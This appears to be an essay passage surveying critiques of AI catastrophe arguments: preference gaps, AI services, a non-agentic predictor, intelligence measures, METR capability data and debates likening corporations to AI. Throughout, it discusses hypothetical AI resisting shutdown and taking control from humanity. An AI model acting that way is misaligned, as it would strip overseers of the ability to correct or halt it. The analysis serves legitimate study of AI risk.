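The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite do not prove what the argument needs. In the most famous, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions. The theorem does not cover exploitation, so showing that an agent must meet the conditions or lose money requires separate money-pump arguments, which rest on their own assumptions.

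Thornley focuses on the condition called completeness. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might not prefer either one. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

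A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. He offers you the album for both, and you accept, since you don't prefer what you have. Then he offers you the egg alone for the album, and you accept again. You now have the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what you started with.

But you can avoid this without filling the gap by following a rule never to accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump of this type. The rule also never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason ahead and has no circular preferences.

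An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising any single utility function. Thornley hasn't shown that advanced AI systems will have gaps in their preferences, and training might remove them. But gaps could matter for safety. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser ranks every option by the number of paperclips, so it would resist shutdown for even a tiny gain. A machine with a gap between shutting down now and running for another day might not resist for a small gain.

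### Intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler's alternative to the single agent is a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task. One translates, another designs a part for a spacecraft, another criticises the design, and others develop new services. Together they could do anything Bostrom expects of a superintelligence, including AI research, so the collection could improve very quickly even if no component modified itself. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay, Drexler compares this to the way people run large projects, such as sending spacecraft to the Moon. Some teams propose plans, others carry out parts of them within a budget, and no single mind controls the whole.

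A system with a limited task has much less reason to seek power. A translation service that has finished a document has no remaining goal to protect, and a service that must limit its use of computing power does worse if it gathers more than it needs. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that if high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, it is also compatible with a small, short-term one.

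He also rejects the idea that a group of rational agents must amount to a single agent. A client can ask one service for a plan and a rival service to find faults in the plan, which would make no sense if the two were one agent. But this check depends on the services being different enough. If a company used copies of one model for both jobs, the critic might miss the same faults the planner missed.

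Drexler's map of intelligent systems has the same weakness as Bostrom's map of minds. Agents may occupy a tiny part of either map and still be what engineers build. Drexler partly recognises this, since he says the crucial question is how wide a range of systems would tend to turn into agents, by design or by accident. He accepts that people could assemble services into a dangerous agent and that competition could produce one unintentionally. He now writes that analyses of instrumental convergence are "often correct given their conditions", but he denies that a highly capable system has to meet those conditions.

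### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the online argument between Russell and LeCun about power-seeking, proposes removing agency from the central system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that AI developers have pursued intelligence and agency together for decades, with human cognition as their model. They too think that people have given AI human traits, but they blame engineers who build those traits in, not just theorists who imagine them. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would generate theories to explain its data and then estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would understand agents without being one.

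Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed version of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they propose changing how the system treats human writing. If the training data contains the sentence "I don't want to die," an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. The Predictor would instead record that a certain person wrote it and try to explain why. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Its developers would never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after they used its predictions. Ordinary software that people could inspect would make any decisions and withhold answers to which the Predictor assigned too high a probability of causing harm.

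Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, for example one that repeatedly underestimated the harm in steps towards a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some Predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is small because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The proof depends on these two arguments. The method for sorting claims from facts is also still a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

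If the design works, it would be a strong counterexample to the idea that great intelligence needs goals of its own. But people could still use it to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that a person could ask the system how to achieve some goal, follow its answer, report what happened and ask again. A program could run the same loop without the person, and the loop as a whole would then be an agent even though the predictor inside it had no goals of its own.

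### One system or many

Whether there would be only one superintelligence is a separate question from whether it would have goals. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the first question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected growth to be spread over many systems. He argued that farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because ideas spread and producers depended on trade. He thought AI projects would likewise buy, copy and share each other's improvements. He also believed that intelligence consists largely of many separate pieces of knowledge, which no small team could quickly gather alone.

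Yudkowsky replied that the economy was the wrong comparison. Fairly small changes to the brain had given humans an enormous advantage over chimpanzees, and chimpanzees did not benefit. An AI that could rewrite its own code might likewise find improvements that its rivals could not use, and each improvement would help it find the next.

Several companies had systems of similar strength in late 2026, which is closer to what Hanson expected. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose prediction is about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving itself. Hanson's objection weakens the case that one machine would take over, but it leaves open what goals each of many machines would have. A world of many superintelligent agents could also go badly for us if none of them cared about humans.

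### Why companies build agents anyway

The most practical defence of Bostrom and Yudkowsky is that companies will build agents because agents are useful. A customer who wants working software would rather have a system that writes, tests and fixes it than one that predicts which code would work. Bengio and colleagues accept this, although they want developers to take a different approach. They think competition between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous.

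Drexler argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents had no compelling advantage over AI services. In 2023 he still thought services reduced the value of such agents, but wrote that language models had made them easier to build than he had expected and that people seemed likely to build them. People have since done so, and by late 2026 models work as agents, alone and in teams. They plan, use tools, check their results and try again when something fails, so the planning agent was not only a human fantasy about machines.

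The agents are still odd examples of a self. Many copies of one model can run at once, each with a different job. An agent with a large task can start new copies, give each a part and combine their results. Nobody has a settled way to decide whether such a team is one agent or many. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services, not as one independent agent, though its title suggests that the services are now agents too.

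Drexler says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that today's "agentic" systems organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. He seems roughly right about where most of their goals come from. A coding agent gets its goal from a user and may get an unrelated one from the next user. Even the character a language model adopts can change with its instructions. But some agents last longer, such as those built with OpenClaw, which persist on a person's computer. Drexler listed persistence as optional for machines, and people now choose it because it is convenient.

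Training also gives a model habits that it carries into every task. If developers reward it for finishing tasks, for example, it may become more persistent at whatever task it has. That persistence is a stable disposition, but it is not the same as a final goal that lasts across all tasks, such as making paperclips. The success of agents is good evidence that useful machines tend to pursue goals for as long as a job takes, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have one permanent goal of its own.

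A superintelligence need not be one agent with stable goals. Whether it is a single system depends mostly on how people design AI and how fast improvements spread. Customers want finished work, and training for results encourages systems to pursue goals, so companies can't freely choose whether their systems pursue them. A superintelligence could have a permanent goal, but this idea has the least support, since neither the coherence argument nor the behaviour of current agents shows that training must produce one.

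Drexler is probably right that the idea of a unified planner began as an idealised picture of a human being. It is therefore anthropomorphic to assume that every intelligent machine must be a unified planner, but the machines people actually build may still be. Companies want AI to do jobs that humans now do, and many of those jobs require remembering a purpose, making a plan and keeping at it for weeks. A machine that can do those jobs will share these traits with humans because its makers needed it to.

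## Whether intelligence is one quantity that confers power

The word "superintelligence" suggests that intelligence is a single quantity and that a machine could have far more of it than people do. Some critics think this idea comes from the way people rank each other. They say that Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend something like the IQ scale past the top and assume that whoever is highest will rule, just as rulers have often assumed that they rule because they are the most intelligent.

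### Past the top of the IQ scale

The IQ scale can't be extended very far because a score is a person's rank in a population, not an amount of intelligence. Testers set the average at 100 and usually make one standard deviation 15 points. About one person in a billion would score 190 or more, which is perhaps eight people now alive. A score of 300 would be a rank in a population far larger than any that has existed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reject IQ as a measure for machines because it compares individuals with a group, and some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others.

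People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and IQ tests measure it. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that debates about *g* had primed people to see intelligence as one linear scale that also covers animals and machines. But a correlation among people need not hold for animals or machines. For example, people who are quick at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is quick at arithmetic and has no vocabulary.

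The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) developed this objection in *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in Wired. He criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single line, like loudness, that rises from a small animal to a genius. He compares the line to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, which is mistaken because bacteria have evolved for as long as we have. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, though its other abilities are modest. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He also expects that a mind built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist.

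However, two minds can be comparable even if intelligence has many dimensions. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, counts an agent as more intelligent if it is better on at least one dimension and no worse on any other. Suppose a person scores 5 for planning, 5 for persuasion and 5 for science. Whether a machine that scores 9, 9 and 2 is more intelligent depends on how much weight science gets. A machine that scores 7, 8 and 6 is more intelligent under any weighting. Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, describes a machine of this second kind, so it doesn't need a single scale. Kelly's objection does count against the graph and any forecast based on it.

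In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book, Pinker objects that people imagine intelligence as an "all-powerful, wish-granting potion" of which animals have a little, humans have more and a future machine would have the most. He thinks intelligence is a "contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. He argues that a mind has to learn about the world one domain at a time, so running a program faster would not make it all-knowing.

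This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything. But people play chess and do quantum physics, which none of their ancestors needed to do, so they must have some general ability to acquire new skills. A machine could have more of that ability without being able to do everything.

### From the mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky also ranked minds on a single scale. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he complained that people imagine a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought the two would be almost the same point on a scale of minds in general, with the mouse and the chimpanzee far below us and plenty of room above. The idiot and Einstein have the same kind of brain, and both can talk, which no chimpanzee can.

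Yudkowsky expected AI to look merely stupid as it passed the mouse and the chimpanzee, and then to go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in perhaps a month. He was trying to correct the forecast of people who think the range of human intelligence is wide, and who therefore expect AI to take a long time to cross it, giving everyone plenty of warning.

The accusation that he stretched the IQ scale is therefore only half right, because he thought that scale covered a negligible part of the possible range. But he still put animals, people and machines on one line, so Kelly's objection applies to him too. The distance between the idiot and Einstein also depends on what one measures. Their brains look much alike, but only Einstein came up with general relativity. Measured by results, the human range can be wide. Chess programs could beat some amateurs in tournaments by the late 1960s,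 but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. An AI might cross the range much faster by improving itself, but the line doesn't show self-improvement.

### Definitions that do not mention people

A stronger reply to the charge is to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions before settling on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into mathematics. In their model an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game that pays for each win. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1. The intelligence of an agent π is

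Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ.

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In words, an agent's intelligence is its success across all environments a computer could simulate, with each extra bit of complexity halving an environment's weight.

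Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next.

A toy version with only three environments shows how the measure favours breadth. The scores here are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
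|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slightly harder puzzle | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | about 0.19 |

Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would score very low for this reason. A crude program that only kept a table of which actions had led to rewards would beat it. They don't know how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They suggest that some learning programs might score nearly as well as a person.

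Yudkowsky proposed another definition in blog posts in 2008, describing intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. He measured optimisation by counting how many possible outcomes are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. If *n* of *N* possible outcomes are that good, the agent's optimisation power is log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. An agent that achieves the fourth-best of 1,024 outcomes has a power of log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits.

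Dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it used gives its efficiency. Natural selection has great optimisation power, but it is not very intelligent on this definition because it works so slowly. To count as intelligent, an agent must also work in more than one domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to build both.

### Who chooses the environments

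*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) calls Legg and Hutter's measure "not anthropocentric" because its terms come entirely from the theory of computation. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone must choose a language (strictly, a reference machine). Legg and Hutter answer that switching between reasonable choices adds only a small constant to the length. However, each environment's weight is a power of two that depends on this length, so a difference of only 20 bits changes the weight about a millionfold.

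*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the right choice of reference machine can make any single environment determine almost the whole score. Someone who cared only about chess could therefore choose a machine that gave Deep Blue a very high score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet they hardly affect the score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and an environment as complex as an office presumably needs more.

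Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either, so people who test real machines have to choose the tasks themselves. Legg and Hutter show how this can go wrong with the example of rats, which learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so an experimenter who tested only their sight would underrate them. Yudkowsky's definition uses the agent's own preferences, but the number of bits depends on how someone divides up the possible outcomes. Thorstad's Dreamland example raised the same difficulty about counting a machine's options.

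Human interests therefore still influence the choice of tasks, but this does little to weaken the argument about danger. That argument is about whether a machine could take control from people, so the relevant environments are those in which people hold power, such as markets, laboratories, computer networks and governments. A machine that outperformed us in most simulated worlds but was helpless in ours would not be a threat. It is reasonable to choose tasks because they matter to people, but it would be a mistake to treat the results as a measure of minds in general.

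### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for danger depends on using the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

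"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, argues that the two premises of the standard argument for existential risk from AI are true in different senses of "intelligence". The premise that humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI requires general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence doesn't follow.

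Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to work out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier and works only with what is on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would stop there. Defenders of the argument expect a superintelligent Go program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

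Häggström replies that all of the machine's reasoning is instrumental, including its reasoning about the off switch. The machine could consider whether something matters more than Go, but if "matters" means "serves my goal", the answer is no. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to get this wrong, just as it would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

On his account, a machine might even change its goal for instrumental reasons. He imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser accepts because this will result in more paperclips.

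Häggström admits that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel bound to follow. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that machines can have stable final goals.

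Häggström is right on the main point, and the example of the general supports him. A general who gives up a battle takes a wider view of the means but still wants to win the war. Similarly, a machine that notices the off switch takes a wider view of the means without gaining a new end.

Müller and Cannon's complaint about Bostrom's wording is fair. His 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", and if wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting, a paperclip maximiser isn't superintelligent. But Bostrom could drop wisdom from the definition and lose very little, since a machine that surpassed people at planning, science and persuasion would be enough for his argument.

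Their point about reflection is stronger for a machine that, like a person, has many competing dispositions and no single goal. Reflection might well change such a machine's goals, but the change could be for the worse, as people have sometimes reasoned their way into cruelty. Müller and Cannon accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage and that they may have made a mistake.

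### From ability to control

A machine could be more capable than people and still be unable to take control from them, because it would also need resources, time and access to the world. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age just by thinking about it, and experiments on living cells take months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Pinker quotes a similar point from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, that an AI might design a better chip in an instant but would then need a factory, energy, materials and specialised equipment to make it.

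Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of thinking and six of trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the four years to about a day and a half, but the trials still take six years. Better thinking might make some trials unnecessary, but the machine can't avoid them altogether.

Delays of this kind affect how quickly a machine could gain power more than whether it could. They are also much shorter in some fields than in others. AI research is one of the fields where thinkism is least mistaken, because many of its experiments need only computers. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible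 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The assessment notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A doubling is far from the leap within days that Bostrom once thought possible, but AI speeding up AI research is the kind of feedback Good described, and Pinker saw no sign of it in 2018.

Pinker also argued that, without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". That may be so, but people do cooperate. Companies give AI agents computers, tools and accounts because the agents can't do much useful work without them. A dangerous machine might therefore have a lot of access before it did anything wrong.

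Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely connected; physicists, for example, rarely run countries. Humanity's power over chimpanzees is better evidence for Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that intelligence confers power. But that power came from a great many people building up tools and knowledge over thousands of years and passing them on, not from a single clever human. Copies of an AI might do the same much faster, but they too would need resources to work with.

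### How uneven AI was in late 2026

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with 50% success. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. The tasks were mostly about software, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

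The models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

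Ability can be uneven even within one kind of work. METR reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The time horizon is not an IQ scale for machines either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. The growth trend in time horizons seems fairly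 solid. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), changing how the analysis treated human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models also perform worse in ordinary work than the trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

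Kelly was right that AI's abilities would be very uneven and that no single scale would capture them. He and Pinker were less right about generality. Pinker called the systems of 2018 idiot savants, with little ability to solve problems they weren't set up for. By late 2026 one model could write software, solve hard mathematical problems, translate and discuss the law. Engineers had built a fairly general machine without first finding a single quantity of intelligence to increase.

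The danger depends less on a machine's average ability than on which abilities it has. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. A machine that excelled at planning, hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it wrote bad poetry, while one serious weakness could leave it dependent on people. Taking control from humanity would be a long, messy project that no computer could score and that a machine might get only one chance to attempt. That makes it more like the judgment tasks that models do badly than the coding tasks they do well. This weakness is probably the best support that current systems offer Kelly and Pinker, but it may not last, because developers are already using AI to build the next models.

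## Whether the fear describes capitalism and colonial rule

Pinker thought that people who fear superintelligence had mistaken ambition, a trait of one primate species, for part of intelligence itself. Other critics think the imagined machine resembles the companies, empires or racial hierarchies around the people who imagined it. This kind of criticism can explain why certain people worry about AI and show what they overlook, but critics refute the worry only if they also find a fault in the argument for it.

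### The strawberry-picking AI

Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (December 2017) discusses a scenario that Elon Musk had described that year. An AI given the job of picking strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually decides that the best way to do so is to destroy civilisation and cover the whole Earth with strawberry fields. People die as a side effect, without any malice on the AI's part.

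Chiang thinks many technologists take this fear seriously, while most people find it absurd, because technologists are used to organisations that behave this way. He says every tech start-up would like to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and gain a monopoly, whatever the damage. Uber, for example, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. According to Chiang, Silicon Valley pictured superintelligence as "no-holds-barred capitalism". He thinks the term is so poorly defined that one could picture a superintelligence in almost any form "with equal justification", such as a kindly genie or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can follow.

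Chiang next turns to insight, which in psychology means recognising one's own condition, as when a patient knows that he is ill. He used to find it odd that the AIs in these stories could solve problems beyond any human but never asked whether their plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them could question their plans, but they gain nothing by it, and they learn to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Governments therefore have to restrain companies from outside, and they had barely regulated the internet. He finds it ironic that people want to build "friendly" AI when nobody made sure that Facebook's and Amazon's goals matched the public good.

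Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He writes that Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude. He is accusing them of projection in the strict sense, not of lying. He argues that if tech companies were using fears of AI to distract people from their own conduct, we would expect Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook to have issued the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent.

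The claim that all pictures of superintelligence are equally justified would undermine Bostrom's forecast if it were true, but the essay never discusses his reason for expecting some behaviour more than other behaviour, which is that resources help with most goals. Even Chiang's mathematician would have a use for every computer on Earth if it wanted to prove as many theorems as possible. A mathematician content with a few theorems would not, so Bostrom's reason doesn't make every such machine dangerous.

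Chiang's account of corporations works against his claim that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. He describes corporations as full of intelligent people but failing to question what they are doing, because nothing rewards them for it. If he is right, a capable system can lack insight. A strawberry picker, like the paperclip maximiser, might also ask whether its plan was a good idea and conclude that it was.

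### Corporations as slow AI

In the speech *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A corporation is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it has goals that it pursues through its staff. It can replace any employee, including the chief executive, as a body replaces its cells.

Stross applies instrumental convergence to firms. Whether they make electric cars, brew beer or sell life insurance, they all have to bring in money to avoid going bust or being taken over by a bigger firm. Firms also try to change the rules they operate under. Mass car ownership needed fuel, roads and laws against jaywalking, and companies paid lobbyists to get favourable laws. Stross describes the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries together as a paperclip-maximising ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents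 as a side effect of selling cars.

Stross also says where the comparison fails. A paperclip maximiser has one goal, whereas a firm has its official purpose, its need for profit, its wish to expand and whatever its current boss wants. Governments have also had some success in restraining firms. Seat belts were not standard in cars in the 1950s, and today's cars are much safer because the law requires it. Stross thinks regulation fails when an industry's own people end up running the regulator, or when technology moves too fast. The European Union's rule on cookie notices appeared in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors.

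If firms with very different purposes all seek money and influence, they are real but imperfect examples of the pattern Bostrom predicts. Much of their behavior comes from competition. Firms that neglect revenue disappear, so the survivors pursue it whether or not anybody reasoned that they should. Bostrom's machine would gather resources because it had worked out that they were useful, even if it had no rivals. Firms are therefore most useful as evidence about AI systems that compete with one another. Firms also consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a firm made up of AI agents might lack that restraint.

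In 2017 Stross saw little sign that self-directed AI was coming or that many people wanted it. Companies have since built agents because customers will pay for them, an explanation Stross himself could easily have given.

A Boing Boing post about the speech (2017) says executives fear the businesses they "nominally command" but can't control, and project that fear onto computers. This differs slightly from Chiang's explanation, which is that they see their own ruthlessness in the machine. Both explanations fit the same facts, and neither comes with evidence that favours it over the other.

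### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that corporations and superintelligent machines are alike, because both are non-human optimisers. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected, and none of them takes account of everything people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values and not care about them.

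Alexander rejects the step from this likeness to the conclusion that fear of AI is absurd. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody offered the budget as evidence against black holes when astronomers were still unsure whether they existed. He thinks Chiang's inference is worse, because the things Chiang compares work by a similar mechanism. Fusion power plants would work like stars, but that is no reason to think nobody will ever build such a plant.

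He then shows how easy it is to explain a theory as projection. By this reasoning, Einstein imagined black holes, stars that suck up everything around them, because superstar physicists like him help science departments suck up resources that should go to the humanities. Physicists imagined chain reactions because they were living through one, in which a discovery about atoms led to a letter to President Roosevelt, then a weapons project, and then the destruction of two cities. Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. Yet black holes, chain reactions and the double helix are all real. A critic who looks for a resemblance between a theory and its authors' lives will nearly always find one, so finding one is very weak evidence of projection.

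Alexander says that as a psychiatrist he hesitates to diagnose projection even in a patient, unless he knows the patient very well. He gives the example of a patient who says her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides she unconsciously hates them herself, and is then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them.

Alexander also argues that Chiang attributes the fear to the wrong people. The theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. He compares this to global warming, which nobody considers a projection of Hollywood's misconduct even though Hollywood celebrities campaign about it.

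Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the email list of the Extropians, a group with a founder in California and, at first, a libertarian slant. So the theory did develop near the culture that Chiang describes, though not inside a company. Chiang would still have to show that the idea of an unstoppable maximiser came from that culture. In 2001, Yudkowsky criticised fellow futurists for assuming that AIs would compete like selfish traders, which is roughly the mistake that Chiang attributes to people who fear AI.

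### Whether Chiang was arguing about AI

Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang in the comments. One, komponisto, said Chiang's essay was really about capitalism, which it called dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. That could be an argument against the danger of AI only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang thinks it isn't. Another reader, yodelyak, said the organisations most likely to build a superintelligence are companies that put money first, so making companies behave better is part of making AI safe.

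Komponisto's defence fits most, but not all, of the essay. Chiang also writes that the fears, though probably genuine, need not "reflect a real threat", and that we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division. Those are claims about AI, and the comparison with corporations doesn't support them. He later argued for them more directly. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang found the idea of an intelligence explosion less plausible the more he scrutinised its assumptions. Alexander had told his readers that he would answer such an argument if Chiang made one.

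Yodelyak's point is the stronger of the two. A machine might resemble a ruthless company because a ruthless company built it. The company chooses what to train the system for, how much to spend on testing and whether to release it before a rival does. Facebook's click-maximising system, which Russell mentioned, is an example. In such cases the company's choices cause the likeness, so it is not a projection, and Chiang's complaints about Silicon Valley become a reason to take the danger more seriously.

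The paperclip story leaves out companies' incentives. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake, which suggests that the remedy is better programming. If companies' incentives are part of the danger, the remedy also includes regulation. Chiang thinks people prefer the puzzle of friendly AI to the problem of regulating an industry because the puzzle is more fun.

### Intelligence as a licence to rule

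Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces the idea that intelligence justifies rule back to ancient Greece. Plato proposed that philosophers should be kings, which was a radical idea at the time. A generation later, Aristotle used differences in reasoning ability to defend the existing hierarchy. He thought that men who worked with their minds should rule those who worked with their bodies, men should rule women, and humans should rule other animals. He considered a person who lacked reason "a slave by nature".

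For most of the next two thousand years, according to Cave, Europeans valued virtues such as piety above cleverness, and rulers justified their power by inheritance or divine right. Aristotle's argument became useful again from the seventeenth century, both to republicans who wanted to replace the hereditary aristocracy with one of talent and to colonial powers that needed to justify conquest and slavery. The colonial powers judged the peoples they conquered to be less intelligent, and therefore unfit to rule themselves or their lands.

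Intelligence testing developed out of the same ideas. Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", set out in 1869 to show that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test only to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everyone. They tested 1.75 million US Army recruits during the First World War. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races in a book that contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

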